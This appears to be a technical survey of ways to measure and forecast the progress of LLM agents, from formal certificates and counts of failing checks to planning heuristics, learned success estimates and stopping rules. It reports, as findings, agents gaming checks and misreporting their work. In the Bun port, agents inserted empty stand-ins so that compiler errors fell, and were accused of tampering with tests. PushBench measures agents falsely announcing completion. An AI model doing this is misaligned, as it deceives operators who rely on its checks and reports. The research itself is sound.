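Another approach uses records of past runs instead of a certificate. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes E-valuator, which reads a verifier's score after each step of a language model's work. It divides the likelihood of the score sequence in a failed run by its likelihood in a successful run, and raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 1/α. By Ville's inequality, the chance of flagging a successful run is at most α. This tests whether a run resembles earlier successes, without checking whether any quantity is falling. The method depends on knowing the score patterns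 of successful and failed runs, and a version that relies on a calibration sample has a weaker guarantee.

### Drafts that stop changing

Some agents work by revision. One model writes a draft, another criticises it, and the first tries again, usually for a fixed number of rounds. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, looked for a quantity that would show when to stop. A small separate model turns each draft into a list of 384 numbers, e, that represents its meaning. The distance between successive drafts is

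dₜ = 1 − cos(eₜ, eₜ₋₁),

which is zero when the two lists point in the same direction.

An earlier version of the project claimed that revision is a contraction, meaning that each round brings any two possible drafts closer together by at least a fixed factor. Banach's fixed-point theorem would then guarantee that the drafts approach one final answer. Shrivastava withdrew the claim because nobody has proved such a factor for a language model, and because the same request can produce different drafts. The paper proves only that the loop stops, which it must because it is limited to six rounds. It treats the shrinking of distances as a conjecture to test.

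The test used 60 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require facts from several passages. Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, served as writer, critic and judge. Shrivastava generated all six drafts for each question once and applied every stopping rule to the same drafts, so differences between the rules could not come from random variation in the drafts.

The distances fell by about 0.009 per round on average, and the trend was statistically significant. But they fell at every step in only about 5% of the 60 trajectories. The average also combines all the questions, so it doesn't establish an expected fall from each state, as a supermartingale would require.

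The distance worked fairly well as a way to save money. A rule that stopped after two consecutive distances below 0.06 used 38% fewer tokens than running all six rounds. The judge's quality score, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.004 lower. That difference is well within the noise, but the results were too noisy to rule out a loss of 0.02. Adding the judge's score to the stopping rule more than doubled token use, because the judge had to read every draft, and did not improve quality.

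The distance was not a useful guide to quality. Six rounds produced an average score of 0.670, while returning the first draft scored 0.700 and used 86% fewer tokens. Choosing the highest-scoring draft for each question would have given 0.785, which is 0.115 above the six-round result, but none of the practical rules came close to finding those drafts. Some of this gap is probably not real, since picking the highest of six noisy scores favours drafts that the judge happened to overrate.

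One question was whether cypress and ajuga are both genera (groups of related species), and the correct answer was no. Over four rounds the draft grew from 16 words to 162, and the distances fell from 0.144 to 0.027 to 0.007. Revision stopped there under the rule, with a quality score of 0.62, down from 0.64 in the previous round. A draft that has stopped changing may still be bad, since a writer that repeated the same wrong answer would have a distance of zero. Revision also had little chance to help in this study, because HotpotQA answers are short and a single draft is often enough. Long reports or large programs might improve more over several rounds.

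### A potential inferred from the agent's behaviour

Song, Cao and colleagues (2025) propose in *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents* that language models implicitly learn a potential, a number for each state that reflects the model's estimate of its distance from the goal, and that agents tend to move towards states with lower values. They describe their evidence as the first discovery of a "macroscopic physical law" in how language models generate text.

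Their argument relies on detailed balance, a property of physical systems in equilibrium. Under detailed balance, a settled process moves from state f to state g exactly as often as it moves from g to f. The potential then follows from the transition probabilities:

ln[P(f → g) / P(g → f)] = β(V(f) − V(g)),

where β is a constant that sets the scale.

In one task, a model received a word whose letters sum to 100 (with A as 1 and Z as 26) and had to produce another such word. Claude-4 went from PERSONAL to ATTITUDE 3,879 times and back only 66 times. Based on an estimated 4,000 attempts from each word, PERSONAL's potential is about 4.1 higher than ATTITUDE's. Both words are equally correct because both sum to 100, so the difference reflects which word the model tends to produce.

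GPT-5 Nano explored more widely and produced 645 different words, which let Song and colleagues check 140 loops of three words. Under detailed balance, the changes in potential around any loop must add up to zero, and they did within measurement error.

In the second task, an agent that used several models had to find a formula that fits a set of data. The researchers recorded 50,228 of its transitions, then searched for an explicit expression for the potential. The best one had 49 parameters. Among 9,769 transitions with an estimated probability above 5%, the potential fell in 69.56%, rose in 25.83% and stayed the same in the rest. The paper uses the term Lyapunov function only for a potential that no possible transition raises, so this one does not qualify. The researchers also calculated these percentages from the same data they used to find the expression.

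Even perfect detailed balance would not provide a ranking supermartingale. Once such a process settles, every move is as frequent as its reverse, so the potential rises as often as it falls. The process tends to stay in low-potential states and may never finish. Those states need not be good ones either, since Song and colleagues note that formulas with lower potential do not necessarily fit the data better.

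Other researchers doubt that detailed balance holds generally. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which studies models that influence their neighbours on a grid, finds no guarantee that the models' choices follow any energy function and reports signs of non-equilibrium behaviour. *A Kinetic Theory of the Gated Self-Evolving LLM Agent* (2026) argues, partly on heuristic grounds, that detailed balance fails for agents that modify themselves, because their proposals are biased by the model's tendencies and by what the agents have already retrieved.

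A proof can also rely on a quantity that an observer may not be able to measure. *TacoMAS* (2026) defines a Lyapunov function for a team of language-model agents, based partly on the team's distance from the nearest locally optimal arrangement. To calculate this function during a run, an observer would already have to know the locally optimal arrangements.

### Restricting the agent to a fixed list of actions

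In *Stable Agentic Control*, Prinos, Brush and colleagues (2026) restrict what the language model can do so that they don't have to model it. Their agents defend company networks by choosing settings for security software. Each agent consults deterministic tools, which always return the same output for the same input, and selects actions from a finite catalog. The software enforces the catalog, so the model cannot invent other actions.

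This lets the researchers prove that the whole system has a Lyapunov function, and they checked the proof in Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The result includes input-to-state stability, which means that a limited disturbance, in this case an intelligent attacker, can push the system only a limited distance from where it should be. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of control systems that contain language models, applies the same idea to the model by treating its errors as an outside disturbance.

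The guarantee covers any controller that chooses from the catalog, however well it chooses. Prinos and colleagues report that their claims held on 282 attack graphs, which are maps of possible routes through real company networks. With Claude Sonnet 4 in control, the attacker's expected payoff was 59% lower than with a simple greedy program, and all 40 runs gave the same result. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also stable and never left the catalog in its 40 runs, but it settled on worse defences. The security company Horizon3.ai presents the research as its own in *Autonomous AI Cyber Defense You Can Trust in Production* and sells a product based on the approach, so independent tests would be valuable.

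A coding agent can write any text into any file, so it has too many possible edits to list in a catalog of practical size. *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (2026) describes an attempt to control an agent by selecting the information its model receives, which faces a similar problem. The paper provides experimental evidence of stability but no Lyapunov certificate, because the system being controlled is the language model itself, which can respond differently to the same information.

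## Counting the checks that still fail

Most agents come with no certificate of progress. Their operators usually split the goal into K items that a program can check, and track V(t), the number that still fail after step t. The same reading as a fraction done is

p(t) = 1 − V(t)/K.

If 12 of 40 checks still fail, V is 12 and p is 0.7. Some researchers also use p as a reward when they train agents, which causes other problems. V and p are reliable measures of progress only if the list of checks stays the same. Ten new checks, all failing, would raise V to 22 and lower p to 0.56, even though the agent has broken nothing. An observer should therefore record K, the total number of checks, along with V.

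### The best score so far

*AgentBoard*, published in January 2024, was an early attempt to score language-model agents in this way. It covers nine kinds of task, from household chores in a text-only world to spreadsheets and websites. For many of them, the researchers wrote a sequence of subgoals by hand. The task of putting a clean egg in a microwave has four: open the fridge, take out the egg, clean it, and put it in the microwave. After each action, a program compares the state with the subgoals. The progress rate is the highest fraction matched so far:

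r(t) = the largest of p(0), p(1), …, p(t).

Because r is a maximum, it can never go down. Suppose an agent must correct ten cells in a spreadsheet, and its fourth action is a faulty formula that ruins six cells it had already corrected.

| Step | Correct cells | Progress rate r | Cells left according to r | Cells actually left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.4 | 6 | 6 |
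| 2 | 8 | 0.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.9 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.9 | 1 | 2 |

At step 4, an observer who relies on r would think that only one cell is still wrong, when seven are. The observer would also miss the recovery, because r stays at 0.9 while the agent repairs five cells in the next two steps. r will not change until all ten cells are correct. The current count shows both the damage and the repair.

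A running maximum makes sense for comparing how far different models get, which was the purpose of *AgentBoard*. It also suits subgoals that are only milestones. An agent that takes out the egg and closes the fridge has undone the first subgoal, opening the fridge, without doing any harm, but a count based on the current state would wrongly show a loss of progress. An observer who uses the current count needs checks for things that should still be true at the end, such as whether the egg is clean.

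### Counting what a verifier has accepted

PushBench (Cai et al., May 2026) tests whether agents keep going until they finish a requested number of items. Its verified count is the number of distinct items the verifier has accepted. Suppose the target is 50 and an agent makes 60 submissions. If 20 are repeats and 5 of the other 40 are wrong, the verified count is 35 and 15 items remain. This count can't go down either, but that does no harm here because later actions don't make an accepted item invalid.

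Cai and colleagues call it a false completion if the agent announces at this point that it has finished, and premature stopping if it gives up or asks the user for help. They also measure the error in any count the agent reports, as a share of the target. If the target is 50 items and the agent claims all 50 when the verifier has accepted 35, the error is 15/50, or 0.3.

The benchmark has two main groups of tasks. In the retrieval tasks, the agent searches a snapshot of one of three Python projects for files or passages that fit a description, and submits their identifiers. It must find 10, 25, 50 or 100 items within 30 to 180 steps. In the work-unit tasks, it works through a backlog of small jobs, such as checking a column in a data file or repairing a file's description. It must complete 3, 5, 10 or 20 jobs within 30 to 160 steps, and a job counts only after a program has checked it. The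 researchers kept the individual items fairly easy so that most failures would come from the agent losing track of its progress.

They compared three controllers, a controller being the part of the harness that carries out the model's actions:

- The standard controller does whatever the model asks, including stopping.
- The verifier-gated controller refuses to end the run until the verified count reaches the target or the budget runs out.
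- The state-tracking controller also keeps a record of the work. In retrieval tasks, it remembers which identifiers the agent has submitted and which search pages it has seen, removes duplicates, and moves a repeated search on to the next unseen page. In work-unit tasks, it tracks which jobs are pending, attempted or passed and steers the agent back to an unfinished one.

The table gives the range of results across three models (GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4), each in two simple harnesses.

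| Controller | Retrieval tasks completed | Share of submissions that were duplicates | Work-unit tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3–31% | 11–88% | 0% |
| Verifier-gated | 3–47% | 22–88% | 0% |
| State-tracking | 69–78% | 0% | 25–50% |

Refusing to let agents stop early helped little. For GPT-4.1 in one harness, this raised retrieval success by 8.3 percentage points (95% interval −2.8 to 22.2), while state tracking raised it by 41.7 points (95% interval 27.8 to 58.3).

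In the work-unit tasks, every run with the verifier-gated controller used its whole budget. The targets averaged 9.5 jobs. GPT-4.1 completed about 2.5 with this controller and about 1 with the standard one, while GPT-5.4 completed none with either. Agents repeatedly returned to the same files, made edits without running the check, or never submitted finished work. The controller had an accurate count throughout but used it only to decide whether the run could end.

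An agent can infer from a count of 15 remaining jobs that it should continue, but not which job to do next. The backlog-tracking controller supplied that information by keeping the status of each job. When the agent got stuck, the controller also intervened, for example by prompting it to run a check after an edit.

Part of the improvement comes from the controller itself. Cai and colleagues tested the parts of the retrieval controller separately with GPT-4.1. Removing duplicates did no better than refusing early stops, and remembering search pages brought success to 44.4%. The full controller reached 72.2% because it also kept a buffer of documents found in earlier searches and used it for submissions. These results measure an agent working with a helpful harness, so they are weaker evidence of the model's own persistence.

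The zeros in the last column also depend on the harness. Two agents with built-in memory and no special controller completed 4% to 50% of the same work-unit tasks. GPT-5.4 had completed no jobs in the simple harnesses, but the memory agents using it finished 42% and 46% of the tasks. In a separate set of coding tasks, the simple harnesses again completed none, while Aider, an existing coding agent, completed 91.7%. So the tasks were feasible, and agents can keep track of progress in more than one way.

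Commercial coding agents did better but still struggled with large targets. Cai and colleagues tested Claude Code (running Sonnet 4.6) and Codex CLI (running GPT-5.4) on the retrieval tasks with targets of 50 and 100 items. Both agents could request the verified count at any time and were told to continue until it reached the target. Each completed 7 of 9 tasks with 50 items but only 3 of 9 with 100. The average number of accepted items stayed high, so many of the failed runs probably ended with most of the required items accepted.

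The researchers then told both agents to keep a checklist of accepted items, duplicates, searched pages and the number remaining. The success rates didn't change. Nine tasks per condition is a small sample, and both products change often, so these results are weak evidence about either company's current agent. They do show that a correct and freely available count is not enough to make an agent finish.

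### A list of features marked as failing

A checklist can still be useful if the harness is built around it. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* (November 2025) addresses two habits of agents that build software over many sessions. They try to write the whole program at once, or they conclude that a half-built program is finished. The remedy is the feature list described earlier, with more than 200 entries that all start as failing. That list was for a copy of the claude.ai chat website, and one entry required that a user could start a chat, send a question and get an answer from the model.

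Each new session begins with an empty memory, so the next agent also uses the list to see what to work on. The bare count in PushBench lacked this information. The agent takes one failing feature, builds it and tests it, and the number of failing features falls by one. The list is in JSON, a strict format for structured data, which according to ZenML was more robust than ordinary text. The format makes careless rewriting less likely but does not prevent it.

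The list also covers only what its author thought to include. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that programs from its earlier harnesses often looked impressive but had real bugs when somebody tried to use them. For example, a single agent working without the newer harness built a program for making video games. Its editing screens appeared to work, but the characters in the game ignored all input.

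Anthropic's newer harness has a second agent that clicks through the running program and tests it against more detailed criteria, including 27 for the level editor alone. That version produced a playable game at more than 20 times the cost, but the game still had bugs in features that the testing agent had not explored thoroughly.

### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

The translation of Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust in May 2026 is a much larger case. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He used an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. His account is detailed, but he has an interest in the result.

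The old program had about 535,000 lines of code. Its tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version. Willison (2026) calls this crucial because the tests could serve as a conformance suite, a standard the port had to match. The agents first translated every file without trying to run anything, then worked through a series of lists.

The first list came from the Rust compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program and reports an error wherever it can't. Sumner's software saved the errors to a file, grouped them by component and divided them among 64 agents working in parallel. In each group of four, one agent made repairs, two looked for mistakes in them, and one applied the corrections. This stage took about 12 hours, according to Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* The second list was the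 test files that failed on Bun's build servers, which run the tests on six combinations of operating system and processor.

| Time | What remained |
|---|---|
| 6 May, shortly after midnight | about 16,000 compiler errors |
| About 12 hours later | no compiler errors |
| First run on the build servers | 972 failing test files |
| Two days later | 23 failing test files |
| A day and a half after that | none on Linux |
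| 14 May | none on any of the six platforms |

The totals fell quickly, but platforms that had passed every test failed again several times before the final run, sometimes because a repair for one platform affected another. The compiler count was misleading for a while because agents substituted empty stand-ins for functions that would not compile. The agents stopped doing this within hours after Sumner changed the instructions.

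Sumner checked by hand that the tests were actually running, then merged the new code on 14 May, 11 days after the start. On one Linux system, the suite contained 60,624 tests that made nearly 1.4 million comparisons. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and he estimates that it would have taken three engineers a year.

### What the tests missed

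By 8 July, the Bun team knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line updated a list of files inside a check that Rust removes from release versions, so the feature worked in development versions but broke in the release. In another, an agent had left a temporary value of 64 where the original used 2,048. This lowered the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded that limit.

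Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, argues in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that the tests could not justify the merge. He asks how a suite that let so many bugs through in the old code could be sufficient for a million lines of new code, which he calls unreviewed. Sumner says that two model reviewers checked every line and that he read a lot of the code himself. Neither Kelley nor Sumner is neutral, since Kelley had fallen out with the Bun team long before.

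*slopcoding at 90k github stars*, a personal blog post, relays complaints about the code from individual commenters. Some programmers said they found unsafe code in the port, and one accused the agents of tampering with tests. Sumner's statement that no tests were skipped or deleted does not rule out tampering, because tests can also be edited.

Kelley's objection is right if the question is whether the program is free of bugs. But in the port, the suite was used only to check that the new version behaves like the old one. A test suite can miss an old memory leak and still catch thousands of translation errors, and this one clearly did. It could only catch errors in behaviour that some test exercised, and no test exercised the behaviour affected by the 19 faults. Gergely concludes that others should attempt such a port only with an extremely robust test suite.

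Later use of the port provides evidence from outside the test suite. Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on Bun, had trouble with memory leaks in the old version and with database connections that did not recover after a pause. Prisma tested the port against the same problems, found that the port handled them, and put it into production. Anthropic's Claude Code has used the port since June. Neither company's use would reveal every remaining fault, but both tested the port under conditions that real users face.

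### Why a count is not a distance

Let R be the set of checks that still fail. For forecasting, the observer would like to know D(R), the expected number of steps needed to pass every check in R without breaking the others. The count V is the size of R. It is proportional to D(R) only if every check takes the same amount of work and no repair affects any other check.

In the Bun port, the number of failing test files fell by 949 in two days, or about 20 an hour. At that rate, the last 23 would have taken a little over an hour, but clearing them on Linux alone took a day and a half, roughly 30 times as long. Some of that time was probably spent waiting for the build servers, since even a single repair requires a new build and a new round of tests. Whatever the cause, an observer who extrapolated from the earlier rate would have underestimated the time left.

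One remedy is to give each check a weight wₖ that reflects how much work it needs, and add up the weights of the failing checks:

W(t) = w₁[1 − c₁(sₜ)] + w₂[1 − c₂(sₜ)] + … + w_K[1 − c_K(sₜ)].

Here cₖ(sₜ) is 1 if check k passes in the state after step t, and 0 if it fails. Setting every weight to 1 gives the plain count again. Suppose that, of the 40 failing tests in the repository example, 35 need 2 steps each and 5 need 40 steps each, for a total of 270 steps. After the 35 easy repairs, the plain count has fallen by 87.5%, from 40 to 5, but the count weighted by steps has fallen by only about 26%, from 270 to 200.

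Somebody has to know the weights in advance, but nobody working on Bun could have said at the start which 23 files would be the last to pass. For a set of simple science experiments, *AgentBoard* judged the existing subgoals too sparse and too unevenly weighted, and wrote new ones. That is possible for a benchmark with known solutions, but an agent's operator usually doesn't have a solution to divide into subgoals.

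Weights also can't represent how checks depend on one another, because a weighted count always adds each check separately. If two tests fail because of the same fault, D for the pair is about the same as D for either one alone. In the plateau run, one faulty module caused all 40 failures, so fixing all 40 took no more work than fixing one. If the repairs for two tests conflict, D for the pair is larger than the sum of their separate D values. No choice of weights is right in all of these cases.

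Dependence can even make the count rise when the work is going well. The compiler reported its list of 16,000 errors only after Bun's agents had removed circular references between components. After the agents had cleared that list, the program still would not start. They had to fix errors in joining the components, and then a crash at launch, before any test could run.

The two lists therefore work best as a lexicographic pair, with compiler errors first and failing test files second.

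Finally, the list may leave out part of the goal, and in Bun's case it left out the main reason for the project. Sumner wanted the new language because the old version kept leaking memory and crashing. The Zig version had used the same test suite, so a program could pass it and still have those faults. To check whether the port had fixed the leaks, the team had to measure memory directly. When they built a sample project 2,000 times in one process, the old version used 6,745 MB and the new one 609 MB.

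## Detours, plateaus and searches that a falling count misses

A count of failing checks is a poor measure of how much work is left, and it doesn't reliably show whether the agent is making progress. It can stay level or rise when the agent gets closer to the goal, and fall when it doesn't. Researchers in automated planning, who write programs that work out sequences of actions, have known since the early 1970s that this happens even on very small problems.

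### A subgoal that the agent must undo

The standard example is the Sussman anomaly, which the computer scientist Gerald Sussman described in his doctoral research. Block C sits on block A, and block B stands beside them on the table. The agent must build a tower with A on B and B on C. It can move one block at a time, and only a block with nothing on top of it. The progress measure is the number of unmet subgoals, which starts at 2.

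Only one of the agent's three possible opening moves, putting B on C, lowers the count. The table compares an agent that makes this move with one that takes the shortest route.

| Moves made | Lowering the count first | Unmet subgoals | Fewest moves left | Shortest route | Unmet subgoals | Fewest moves left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | 2 | 3 | start | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | B onto C | 1 | 4 | C to table | 2 | 2 |
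| 2 | B to table | 2 | 3 | B onto C | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | C to table | 2 | 2 | A onto B | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | B onto C | 1 | 1 | | | |
| 5 | A onto B | 0 | 0 | | | |

Putting B on C satisfies a subgoal but buries A under two blocks. The count of unmet subgoals falls from 2 to 1, but the distance to the goal grows from 3 moves to 4 because the agent has to take B off again. The shortest route begins with a move that satisfies neither subgoal. Starting with the other subgoal doesn't help, because once A is on B, B cannot move onto C until A comes off.

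In planning, a heuristic is a number that estimates how far a state is from the goal. Hill climbing means always choosing a move that lowers it. Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026), in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, describe how hill climbing gets stuck on a plateau, where no move lowers the heuristic, or in a local minimum, where every move raises it. The planner in *The FF Planning System* (2011) escapes by searching ahead until it finds a lower value. This is certain to work only if the task has no dead ends, which are states from which the agent can no longer reach the goal. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) gives an example of a dead end from a set of rover problems. Each rock sample is available only once, so the task becomes impossible if a rover that cannot reach the lander picks one up.

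### Subgoals that stay achieved

Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, calls a set of subgoals serializable if the agent can achieve them in some order without ever having to undo one. He blames the trouble with stacking blocks on the choice of subgoals. Adding the subgoal "C on the table" and building from the bottom up removes the problem. A plain count of the three unmet subgoals would still fall if the agent put B on C too early, so an observer should count a subgoal as done only when all the earlier ones are done. The premature move then leaves the count at 3, and the shortest route gives 3, 2, 1, 0.

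Rubik's Cube has no such easy repair. Once a solver has finished the top face, turning any of the four side faces carries three pieces out of the top layer. Turning the bottom face leaves the top layer intact but only rotates the bottom layer. To place the remaining pieces, the solver has to break the finished face and rebuild it. Korf notes that every published solution undoes earlier subgoals at least temporarily.

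Korf also tested whether the number of correct pieces indicates the distance to the solution. The 2×2×2 cube has 3,674,160 states, few enough for a program to find the fewest moves needed to solve each one. The average was 8.76 moves and the maximum 11. Korf tried four scores, such as the number of pieces in the right position and orientation, and averaged the true distance over all states with the same score. Nearly all the averages were within 10% of 8.76, and the states that scored closest to a solved cube were further away than average. For a randomly scrambled cube, then, a score is almost no help in estimating the distance. It might do better along the route of one particular method, which passes through only a tiny part of these states.

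*A Program That Learns to Solve Rubik's Cube* (Korf, 1982) describes a program that solves the full-sized cube using a table of 238 macros, which are fixed sequences of turns. Each macro puts another piece in place and, by its last turn, restores all the pieces that were already correct. The number of correct pieces rises steadily when counted only at the end of each macro, but during a macro, pieces that were already correct may be out of place for up to 16 turns, the length of the longest macro. Korf knew that limit because his program had worked out all the macros in advance.

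Even when subgoals are serializable, the count of unmet subgoals can stay level for very long stretches. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) shows that a problem with n serializable subgoals can need a solution whose length grows exponentially with n. The count can fall at most n times along the way, so most steps in such a solution don't lower it.

### A repair that raises the failure count

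Suppose the 40 failures in the repository example come from a function that many parts of the program call. The agent spends 99 steps writing a replacement that takes its inputs in a different form, and installs it at step 100. Another 50 tests now fail because the rest of the program still calls the function the old way. The agent then updates the calls, repairing one test every two steps. Programmers call this kind of restructuring refactoring.

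| Step | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 280 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing tests | 40 | 40 | 90 | 65 | 40 | 15 | 0 |
| Steps left | 280 | 230 | 180 | 130 | 80 | 30 | 0 |

The count is highest at step 100, when more than a third of the work is done. At step 200 it is back to 40, the same as at the start, but the agent is now 80 steps from success instead of 280. An observer might conclude from the count that two-thirds of the budget had achieved nothing.

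### Search for information

An agent can also make progress by learning something, without changing anything that the tests measure. Suppose a program worked 1,024 commits (recorded changes) ago and one of those commits introduced a fault. The agent checks the version halfway along. If that version works, the fault came later; otherwise it was already there. Each check halves the number of candidates, so ten checks reduce it from 1,024 to 1. Throughout the search, the current version fails the same 40 tests. An agent that ruled out one commit at a time would still have 1,014 candidates after ten checks, and it would also show 40 failing tests.

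The remaining uncertainty does show the difference. For N equally likely suspects, it is

U = log₂ N,

which is the number of yes-or-no answers still needed. In the search by halving, U falls from 10 to 0, by 1 with each test. If the suspects have different probabilities p₁ to p_N, the general formula is Shannon's entropy:

U = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p_N log₂ p_N).

New evidence never raises this quantity on average, so it is a supermartingale, but a surprising result can raise it. Suppose the agent gives one commit a 90% chance of being the culprit and divides the other 10% equally among 64 others. U is then about 1.1. If a test clears the first commit, the other 64 are equally likely and U rises to 6, although the agent has just avoided a serious mistake.

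An outsider can compute U given a complete list of suspects, reproducible test results, and a rule for which suspects each result eliminates. A search through a commit history meets these conditions if a single commit caused the fault and the test is reliable. If an update to an outside library caused the fault, the search still ends by identifying one commit, incorrectly. More often, an agent reads code and forms ideas about the cause. The list of suspects then exists only in its notes, so the outsider has to rely on the agent's report of U.

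*AdaPlanBench* (2026), a planning test, avoids this problem by revealing some constraints only when the agent's plan violates them. It ends the run after two consecutive turns that reveal no new constraint, so a failed plan counts as progress if it reveals one.

### The measure that would always work

The cost-to-go D*(s) is the smallest number of steps from state s to the goal. For any state from which the agent can still reach the goal, other than the goal itself,

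D*(s) = 1 + the smallest D*(s′) among the states s′ that one step can reach.

The "fewest moves left" in the table of blocks is the cost-to-go, which falls by exactly 1 at each step of a shortest route, even when a step undoes a subgoal. It would cover a search for information only if the state also included what the agent knows.

Anyone who could compute D* could solve the task by always moving to the next state with the lowest D*. Korf made the same point about Rubik's Cube, where subgoals of the form "get one move closer" are serializable, but the only known way to check them was exhaustive search.

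Setting a weaker requirement for the heuristic doesn't avoid the difficulty. Pereira and colleagues call a heuristic direct if it guarantees that hill climbing from the initial state never gets stuck. Such a heuristic exists exactly when the task is solvable, and finding one for a single task is as hard as solving that task. *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* (2023) proves the related result that a series of subgoals that needs no search between them is already a complete method for solving the problem.

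The effort can be worthwhile when one heuristic serves many similar tasks. Pereira and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write heuristics for ten kinds of planning problem. A program searched small training tasks for a state where hill climbing would get stuck, and returned it to the model as a counterexample. With hill climbing alone, the final heuristics solved an average of 623 of 900 test tasks, while the FF planner's heuristic solved 30. Only one of 2,700 attempts failed because no move lowered the heuristic's value, and the other failures ran out of time.

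One of the corrections resembles the refactoring. Two blocks had to swap places, and each was in the other's way. The model's first heuristic gave the starting state a value of 4, but both possible first moves raised it to 5. The corrected version counted this detour from the start by adding 2 for the mutual blockage, so the value fell from 6 to 5. The model could do this because planning problems come with complete rules, unlike code repositories or websites.

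### Learned estimates

For an agent whose actions involve chance, the natural substitute for the cost-to-go is the probability of success from the current point:

q(t) = P(success | everything up to step t, this agent, the remaining budget).

*AgentPRM* (2025) trains a model to predict a value of this kind after each action. Even a perfect q would behave differently from a progress measure. It already accounts for what the agent is likely to do next, so its expected next value equals its current value. If an agent has a 44% chance of success now, its chance after one more step will still be 44% on average. The chance of failure, 1 − q, therefore does not fall on average, even for a good agent.

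Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured q directly in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They took 47 failed attempts by a Qwen3.6-27B agent to repair real programs, restored each attempt at many intermediate steps, let the agent continue several times from each step, and ran the tests on the results. In 35 of the 47, the largest drop in q came at or before the agent's first edit. In one case, a file search at step 6 pointed the agent to the wrong part of the program, and the success rate fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32. A count of failing tests could not have shown this drop, because the agent had not yet changed any code.

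This method took an average of 331 extra runs for each failed attempt, far too many for live monitoring. In a simulation on the measured curves, it found the exact decisive step only 28% of the time.

Estimates that take less compute rely on patterns from earlier runs. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model score unfinished coding runs against criteria written for each task. With eight Nemotron 3 Ultra runs to choose from, picking one at random solved 58.6% of tasks, picking by the early score solved 67.6%, and a perfect choice would have solved 76.2%. In a separate training experiment, when only one run in a pair passed the final tests, the score favoured that run 60.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

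Estimates can be more accurate with more information about the task. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, report scores that rank a successful run above a failed one up to 95% of the time, but the scores came from a separate predictor for each task, trained on other runs of that task with known outcomes. An operator who already has a successful run has less need of a forecast. Estimates may also transfer poorly, since *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) notes that models trained to score individual steps often fail on new tasks or environments.

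A failing test shows that the current program has a particular fault, and anyone can rerun the test. An estimated 30% chance of success is a forecast about one agent with one budget, and the outcome of a single run cannot prove it wrong.

### How long to wait

Without a reliable estimate, an observer can use a patience window, ending the run after k consecutive steps without a new lowest count. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) traces such rules to neural network training, where engineers stop once performance on held-out data stops improving. Shrivastava used a window of two rounds for revising drafts, because a single round without progress could be chance.

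The table shows when four runs of the repository task would end. The steady and plateau runs come from the original example, and the agent in the stalled run never repairs anything.

| Patience k | Steady repair | Refactoring | Long plateau | Stalled agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | solved, step 280 | unsolved, step 50 | unsolved, step 50 | unsolved, step 50 |
| 202 | solved, step 280 | solved, step 280 | unsolved, step 202 | unsolved, step 202 |
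| 260 | solved, step 280 | solved, step 280 | solved, step 260 | unsolved, step 260 |

The best window depends on how many of the runs that show no improvement would succeed if allowed to continue. Suppose that ten runs show no improvement after 50 steps, and that two are refactorings and eight are stalled. Extending the window from 50 to 202 steps uses another 1,676 steps and gains two successes, or 838 steps per success. If fresh runs succeed half the time and use at most 300 steps each, restarting takes no more than 600 steps per success on average, so it is better than waiting. If five of the ten runs are refactorings, waiting takes 382 steps per success and is better than restarting.

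Resetting the window after any fall in the count, even one that doesn't reach a new low, would let the refactoring continue with k = 102. But an agent that kept breaking and repairing the same test could then use up the whole budget.

An observer can also limit how far the count may rise above its lowest value. A limit of 20 would end the refactoring at step 100. A limit of 50 would allow the refactoring, but would also let an agent break 50 working tests by mistake. It would still immediately stop an agent that broke 60 tests at step 10, while a patience window of 202 would not.

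Ordered stages handle the refactoring better. The first entry of a lexicographic pair is 1 while the old function is in place and 0 afterwards, and the second is the number of failing tests. The pair falls from (1, 40) to (0, 90) at step 100 and keeps falling after that. A patience window of 100 is now enough, so a stalled agent wastes 100 steps instead of 202. However, somebody has to define the stages before the run, and the agent discovered the need for a new function only while working. If agents can add their own stages, they can also restart the patience window at any time.

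Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, measured the trade-off on real coding runs. Their monitor, a small language model, reads the task and the agent's last eight steps and predicts failure. They compared it with a rule that uses only the number of steps taken. These are the results for a Qwen3.6-27B agent:

| Target share of good runs stopped | Failing runs caught by monitor | Failing runs caught by step count | Tokens saved by monitor | Tokens saved by step count |
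|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30.5% | 19.8% | 20.4% | 11.4% |
| 10% | 45.5% | 29.9% | 28.0% | 22.1% |
| 25% | 68.3% | 50.9% | 49.0% | 33.7% |

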